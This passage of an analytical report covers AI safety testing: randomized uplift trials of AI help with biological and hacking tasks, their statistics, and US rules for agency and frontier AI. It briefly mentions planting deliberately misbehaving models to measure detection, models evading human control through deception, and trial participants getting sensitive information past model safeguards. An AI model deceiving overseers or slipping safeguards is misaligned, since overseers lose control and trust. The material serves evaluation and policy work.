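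Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The FDA is considering such a standard for medical devices.

Another critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. In his reply to Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a leading company can raise the industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly. He lists steps that cost Anthropic business, including strong biological safeguards and support for a Californian AI safety law.

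This is a reasonable case that Anthropic does more than the law requires, but it does not answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to companies having the final say over risks that other people bear.

A better defence is that Starr's method is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can use the records of many similar pumps to estimate how often one will fail, but nobody has such records for pathogens made with a chatbot's help. A legislature could adopt a limit of one in 10,000 and still be unable to tell whether a model met it. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that a company that cannot estimate a risk should not accept it on everyone's behalf.

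Some people in AI safety would agree with that. Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop in exactly this situation, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that AI safety advocates weaken standards to speed up adoption. Cotra wants shared technical standards for the whole industry, including internationally.

### The cost of waiting for proof

A common objection to efficacy rules is that people go without useful products while the trials run. The Kenyan results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. For a chain of clinics with 100,000 patients a year, waiting another year for better evidence could mean up to 1,300 failures that the tool would have prevented, or it could avoid about 100 that the tool would have caused. A manager who had to decide without that evidence would probably switch the tool on.

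Economists have made the same complaint about drugs. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. But the number had begun to fall before the law passed, and it fell in Britain too, so the amendments were probably not the only cause.

The AI Now Institute answers that a regulator can adjust the proof it requires to suit the product. The FDA and a drug's maker agree on an end point, the outcome by which a trial will judge the drug. Sometimes they use a surrogate end point, such as the size of a tumour, which researchers can measure long before they know whether the patient will recover. By the same logic, a regulator could require a quick test for software that drafts appointment letters and a long trial for software that recommends treatments.

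Surrogate measures save time but can mislead. In Kenya, the quality of the clinicians' notes was in effect a surrogate for the patients' health. A regulator relying on the notes would have approved AI Consult, but one requiring fewer treatment failures would have rejected it.

The critics can also point out that patients lose nothing from a delay if the product doesn't work. If the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model had waited a few months for a study of old records, their patients would have lost little. Checking a product after release is less effective than checking it before, because the FDA has much less power over a company once its product is on sale. A hospital chain can reduce the conflict between testing a tool and releasing it quickly by introducing it gradually and choosing at random which clinics get it first. The clinics still waiting then serve as the comparison group.

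Hazard rules cause delays too. While OpenAI held back Astra, network defenders could not use it. These delays can also be harder to end. A clinical trial finishes on a planned date, but a developer that has to rule out a hazard may find that nobody can justify the assumptions needed to do so.

### Evidence that would meet each burden

To show that AI Consult works, its makers would need a trial large enough to detect a realistic improvement in an outcome that matters to patients. The confidence interval for the improvement would have to exclude zero, and the improvement would have to be large enough to justify using the tool. The trial should also count harms, since a regulator has to weigh them against the benefit. Its results would apply to clinics and staff similar to those in the study. A narrower product such as UpDoc's could need only a check that the software follows the clinician's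 plan and a smaller trial that measures blood sugar.

To rule out a misuse hazard, someone other than the developer would have to set a margin in advance, and the trial's whole confidence interval would have to fall below it. Participants would need a model that does not refuse requests, good tools, and enough time to learn to use them. Specialists would have to confirm that a person who failed the stand-in task could not do the real one by another route. The trial would also need a positive control, which checks that it can detect an effect when there is one. For instance, a third group could get help from a human expert. If that group did no better than people working alone, the task would be a poor way to detect help of any kind.

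To test how well misalignment is detected, researchers could train some models to misbehave, give them to testers without revealing this, and count how many the testers catch. This would estimate the detection rate that METR was unsure about, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers had thought to train. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Using these methods together helps if they miss different problems. A developer that cannot estimate how much the methods miss may still be able to argue, as METR did, that its model is too limited to cause a catastrophe, but it has to make that argument again for each more capable model.

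## Randomized trials that measure whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Uplift trials, such as OpenAI's weapons test of GPT-4o, use a design borrowed from medicine. Researchers usually give one randomly chosen group an AI model and the internet, and the other group only the internet. The difference between the groups' results estimates the model's marginal risk on the task, since a criminal without AI would still have search engines, textbooks and videos.

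### What carries over from drug trials

Trials of AI can use some features of drug trials with little change. Researchers can register a trial by recording its main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results, so that they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. They can also keep graders from learning which participants had AI.

Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have the AI, because no placebo exists for a language model, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. People who know they have the weaker tools may give up sooner, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

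Recruitment also differs from that of a drug trial, which enrols people with the disease. Researchers can't enrol terrorists, so they use students, scientists or contractors, who have no strong reason to succeed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do.

The hardest practical problem is keeping the control group from using AI. A drug company usually controls the supply of an experimental drug, but people in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot at home. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants who know each other may share what a model told them.

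Researchers disagree about what counts as "uplift", the effect these trials measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance, while AISI reserves the word for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The paper proposes 33 guidelines, including keeping the model version fixed and checking whether participants follow the rules. Existing standards for medical AI trials don't fully solve these problems, because they assume a clinical setting and a product that stays the same.

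### The first trials of weapons planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) tested two language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. Three extra teams, all with a model, lacked some of the expertise the other teams had.

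Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 on its biology and on its practicality. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, which penalizes a plan that scores very low on either one. A plan that scored 9 and 1 would get 3, whereas its ordinary average would be 5.

The plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than the control teams' plans. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help plan such an attack, but a comparison with four control teams cannot support so strong a conclusion. They acknowledged that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model.

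OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of GPT-4, which preceded the company's similar test of GPT-4o. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Participants answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat, usually taking about three hours in total. Graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

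With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither rise was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made many comparisons and so required stronger evidence for each one. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had made only that comparison. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms from chance differences, but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI argued that missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, so ordinary statistical methods may be a poor fit for this kind of test.

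Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither study was conclusive and that both were most useful for planning better ones.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for Claude Opus 4 compared groups of 8 to 10 contractors, one with basic internet resources and the other with those resources and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, presumably because it looked only at recent models.

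Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combined this trial with expert red-teaming and tests of the model alone. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the evaluations supported this decision. The decision is easier to defend as a precaution, because Anthropic didn't need to prove that the danger was real.

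A later trial tested people on a virology task. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the control group scored 0.27 on average, and people using a version of Mythos Preview that could act on its own scored 0.68. People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement, but a plan with four critical mistakes would probably still fail.

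### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these trials graded written work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

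All participants had four hours of training in using language models before a random draw put 77 of them in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers and gave the two groups separate rooms. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group admitted using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

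Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed them so that assessors could not tell which group had produced each one. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the standard for the virus task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before learning who was in which group.

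The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial did not show that AI helped, but its results are compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate.

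Among the secondary outcomes, the clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, narrowly missing statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% versus 62.5%), though dropping absentees can make the groups less comparable. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. It did slightly better on every other task except assembling DNA, but chance could easily explain those differences.

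Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about what is plausible. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the analysis's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The analysis uses much more of the data than the main outcome does, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

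The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. For each of 21 steps, more people completed it in the AI group than in the internet group, which suggests that AI helped novices start the tasks and make progress even when they didn't finish.

### Bad advice and missing practice

Some people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain through experience and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in its models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

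But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given bad advice. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, studied the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones.

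In their last attempts, only 33 people in the AI group used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 16% of the whole group but 41% of those who followed a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models, although people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway.

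### Trials of work done on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on biology problems that required no laboratory work. The AI models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Participants answered questions, designed experiments and wrote programs, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert results.

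Ten participants, who answered the written questions, were not randomly assigned but alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The effect is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, as GPT-4o did in the UK medical trial. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

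In cybersecurity, *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports a controlled study of penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Participants with access to a language model did better on average but were also substantially more likely to test systems outside the agreed limits.

Uplift trials matter less for hacking than for biology because a model can now carry out some attacks without human help, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's simulated network. Biology still requires somebody to handle the equipment, but this may change. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and coordinate the instruments. People still had to prepare materials and deal with breakdowns, and nobody has measured how much such a laboratory would help a novice.

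### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of people can complete a task without AI and 10% can complete it with AI. Researchers want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part of the formula measures how much results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about causes, which would raise the number to about 730. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but with a fixed number of participants it would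 make a real hazard easier to miss.

Hong and colleagues had about 77 people in each group. By this formula, they had only a 22% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the rate they observed, which is higher partly because they tested only for an improvement. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, but far fewer did in both groups.

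The same method roughly estimates the smallest effect that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting. For the graded trials, it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and ignores any correction for multiple comparisons.

| Trial | Size of the groups | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 teams without AI, 8 with it | Average AI team beats about 95% of control teams |
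| OpenAI, experts or students | 25 and 25 | Average AI user beats about 79% of the control group |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 each | Average AI user beats about 90% of the control group |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 | Success rises from 5% to about 19% |

The null results are therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of their time, since even a small trial can detect one, but weak evidence against a moderate effect. Small trials that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

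*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further, drawing on an attempt to run such a trial to recommend replacing significance tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes the way people work. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis shows how useful such detail can be. The recommendation is based partly on the view that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, but developers have to make yes-or-no decisions, as Anthropic did about the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They can't use a description to estimate how likely they are to have missed an effect.

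### Experts, novices and hands-on skill

A trial with novices poorly predicts how much AI would help a skilled attacker, who can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. However, OpenAI gave only the experts a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the difference may have come from the model rather than their expertise.

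Trials with novices are still useful for testing whether AI increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, but Anthropic has largely moved on from that question. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic now asks whether a model can replace experts or greatly speed up their work, and the reviewers want it to run more evaluations with human participants. In September 2026, WDBO reported that Anthropic believed its 2025 models had been well below the level of meaningful help to sophisticated users, but could no longer be certain about its current ones. Testing whether models help experts will be difficult because experts are scarce and can already do many of the tasks, so a trial would have to measure their speed or the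 quality of their work.

Some critics doubt that a lack of information is what stops attackers. OpenAI's own study supports them, since its participants found detailed instructions online more easily than the company had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare. OpenAI thought attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise. If so, controlling materials and equipment might help more than changing a chatbot, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for putting most defences outside the model.

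In reply, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that lack of experience is therefore a weak protection. The laboratory trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the three central tasks after eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, so most beginners do face practical obstacles.

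### Stand-in tasks and secrecy

The laboratory trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or combine the tasks into one process, so their success rates would overstate how often novices could complete such a project. The trial could overestimate or underestimate the benefit of AI, since a model might help a lot with planning and purchasing or not at all. An attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, work with others and use AI at home. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold effect on computer tasks, while Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory, so the choice of tasks to represent a real project can determine whether a result looks alarming.

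More realistic tasks create a security problem. OpenAI withheld its questions and grading criteria, and based each question on a different biological agent so that no participant would learn a complete process. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. It also kept the trial small, which reduced statistical power, partly because each repetition would expose more people to dangerous information. The results can also be sensitive, because a report of exactly where AI helped most could guide an attacker.

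Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the work. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using harmless laboratory tasks. An advisory board of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security considered the risks and approved publication, and the researchers released their analysis code. Such a trial is easier to repeat and enlarge than one in which people plan an attack.

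### What a decisive trial would need

A decisive trial would need a task that enough people can complete, as well as the margin, the positive control and the model without refusals described in the previous section. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4, as the pooled laboratory estimate suggests. Detecting this effect with 80% power would take about 2,200 people in each group if 5% succeed without AI, but about 250 if 30% do. Researchers could raise the success rate by allowing more time or by making the main outcome an intermediate step that a real project would also require. They should run a pilot large enough to estimate that rate, because even the experts and skilled forecasters whom Hong and colleagues surveyed overestimated it.

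The trial would also need participants at several levels of skill, including people with some laboratory training, and pay that rewards success. The AI group should get more than four hours of training, since 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The model should be recent enough that the result applies to the models people can use when the trial is published.

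Even a trial with 250 people in each group would require about 74,000 hours of laboratory time if participants attended as often as those in Hong and colleagues' trial did. That is more than three times the hours that trial used. Several laboratories could share the work if they used the same tasks, grading and definition of uplift.

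## United States rules for agency AI and for frontier models

A laboratory trial that large would be expensive, and developers have mostly chosen their own tests. The US government began to intervene in October 2023, when it ordered developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, to report certain test results. Five months later it ordered its own agencies to test the AI they use. Because both rules came from the same administration, the two kinds of test can be compared fairly directly as legal requirements.

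### The rules of 2023 and 2024

The first rule, in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These had at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights), were useful in many contexts, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

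A developer cannot know whether a model meets such a definition until somebody has tested it. The order therefore used computing power as a temporary trigger, until the Department of Commerce chose a better one. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

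By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters would pass 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters, large enough to meet the order's definition, would need about 330 trillion. The temporary trigger was much narrower than the definition and could miss a smaller model that was dangerous, but a developer could calculate before training began whether a model would reach it.

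Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication. Read strictly, this interim rule did not require companies to run any of these tests.

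The second rule was M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares it with the memorandum that later replaced it. M-24-10 applied to AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights or safety. One example of this high-stakes AI is REACH VET, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Agencies had to test such AI in real-world conditions, check that its benefits were real and keep monitoring it in use.

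| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | M-24-10 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer trains, or plans to train, a very large model | An agency uses AI in decisions that affect rights or safety |
| Tester | The developer | The agency |
| Question | Could the model help with weapons or hacking, or escape control? | Does the AI work in its setting, and are the benefits worth the risks? |
| Reader of the results | The Department of Commerce | The agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board |
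| Consequence of failure | None specified for a bad result | The agency stops using the AI or waives the requirement |

An agency that could not meet the requirements had to stop using the AI or get a waiver. The order did not prevent a developer from releasing a model, even after reporting that it helped novices make weapons. The stricter consequence therefore applied to the smaller potential harm, probably because a president can direct agencies' use of AI but needs a statute to control what companies sell. The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence.

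### Classified tests of hacking ability

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements had given NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish test results.

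Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview brought the subject back. In June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The process would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

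Thirty days would be a big improvement on the four that AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the order makes thirty days the maximum and sets no minimum.

Executive Order 14409 does not require the developer of a covered model to delay its release or add safeguards. The designation mainly gives the government and selected defenders early access, much as Project Glasswing did. This head start would help less with a model that could design pathogens, because nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen within a month. The order's tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or self-replication. The 2023 order had required developers to share any existing test results on those two risks.

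The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from safety (making AI follow human values) to security against outside threats. It warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the danger.

The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch an error, and proposes adding outside assessors.

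### Export controls and voluntary participation

The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. An analysis in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have done so, because it cites no statute that would allow licensing.

Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power and applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The public lost access to them until 1 July. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

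The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

The description "de facto licensing" is partly right, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its products is not entirely free to refuse a request. But a proper licensing system would specify what a developer had to prove and let the developer appeal if the government turned it down. OpenAI's release was held up for 12 days with no published standard to meet.

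### A framework that the public cannot read

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the voluntary framework was finished by its August deadline. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that it explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published.

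In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

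Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to the government's letter of 30 October. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret and privileged internal documents. The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026.

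It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on published tasks, and an attacker could learn from them which methods the government fears most. These reasons apply much less to the terms of participation. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The computing threshold in Executive Order 14110 was roughly such a screen.

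Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AISI has published some of the most informative tests of American models. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the framework cannot completely ban OpenAI from sharing models this way, unless OpenAI got an exception.

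### What agencies have to do before using AI

The agency rule changed less. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum merges AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one category, "high-impact AI". It lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets benefits. An agency can decide that a particular use is not high-impact, but must explain why in writing.

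Under the testing clause, agencies "must develop pre-deployment testing" and prepare risk-reduction plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes and identify expected benefits to the AI ...". This requires domain validation, since it concerns a particular use and what the agency hopes to gain from it. But the clause does not set a pass mark or specify a study design. A randomized trial would satisfy it, and a quick test on old records probably would too.

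Many agencies buy AI as a service and cannot inspect the model. Under M-25-21, they may test it by sending it questions and observing the answers, or they may give test data to the vendor and get the results. With the second method, the company that wants the sale runs the test. M-25-21 also encourages agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

Before deployment, the agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in the system or in how people use it. The agency must safely discontinue any use that does not meet the requirements.

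The memorandum also has several exceptions:

- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary.
- Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Where possible, people must be able to opt out.
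- Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the testing rules, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

The pilot exemption looks odd compared with drug regulation, where regulators supervise a new drug's first human trials especially closely. It is partly defensible, because a small pilot is a good way to learn whether AI works in real use. However, the memorandum does not define "limited", so a pilot could affect thousands of people before anyone had tested the system.

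Langevin judges the new rules looser than the old ones. M-24-10 required agencies to notify the public in plain language and to offer people a way to opt out of AI that affected their rights. The new rules drop both duties but still require agencies to offer appeals where appropriate. Langevin also expects uneven results, because some chief AI officers have expert staff while others do the job alongside unrelated work.

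### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to apply the new practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and read their public lists of AI uses.

Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had filled in all nine compliance fields for them. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The rule therefore seems to have taken some untested or poorly documented AI out of service, and most voluntary guidelines lack evidence of a similar effect.

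A completed field is still weak evidence that a system works. A patient would want to know how often the colonoscopy software misses a growth and whether anyone has checked it at hospitals like theirs. An entry for Epic's sepsis model could probably have looked respectable too, based on the company's own figures.

Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about somebody's rights. But employees can ask Copilot about almost anything, so the agency has to know what they use it for to classify it correctly. General-purpose assistants are just as hard to classify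 under medical device law.

Some claims of compliance did not match the public records. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own list showed that the monitoring procedures and independent review were unfinished. The State Department had not provided information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact.

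Five departments had neither posted an updated list nor answered FedScoop: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Commerce, which includes NIST, and Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, play a large part in testing other people's AI. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them. A partial government shutdown had limited that department's operations, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the deadline had been known for a year. Without the updates, the public cannot tell whether these five departments tested any of their AI.

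### Public rules with weak enforcement

Under M-25-21, each agency largely controls its own compliance. The agency decides whether a use is high-impact, appoints the reviewer and can waive the requirements. The budget office can ask for documents, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a badly tested system cannot rely on it for a remedy. Poor compliance predates this administration. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules could be verified as completed.

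Even so, a reporter could discover NASA's unfinished review because the rule and the list were both public. Nobody could write a similar article about the frontier framework, because outsiders do not know which models the NSA has tested, whether any crossed the threshold or what the developers did about it. The secret framework may still influence companies more than the public rule influences agencies, since the government has shown that it can take a model off the market and an agency that leaves a field blank has less to fear.

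An ideal arrangement would probably combine elements of both approaches. The government could keep its hacking tasks classified but publish how many models it tested, how many crossed the threshold and how much time it allowed for each test. For agency AI, it could publish error rates and sample sizes along with the completed fields.

### Systems and dangers outside both rules

M-25-21 covers only federal agencies. A private hospital, bank or landlord can use the same software without following the memorandum, although other laws may apply, such as medical device rules for some products. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

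Trump issued a separate directive for national security work three days after Executive Order 14409. It calls for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and ensuring that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. These aims are sensible, but outsiders can do little to check whether the systems meet them.

The hacking tests do not cover accuracy or biological dangers. A model could go through the NSA's process and still give patients bad advice. The framework also depends on developers joining it, and Chinese companies have little reason to do so. If a model's weights are public, the tests cannot cover later retraining.

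M-25-21, which covers agency AI, includes outputs that make it easier for people to do deliberate harm in its list of possible risks. But its testing clause does not require anyone to look for hazardous abilities unrelated to the agency's purpose.

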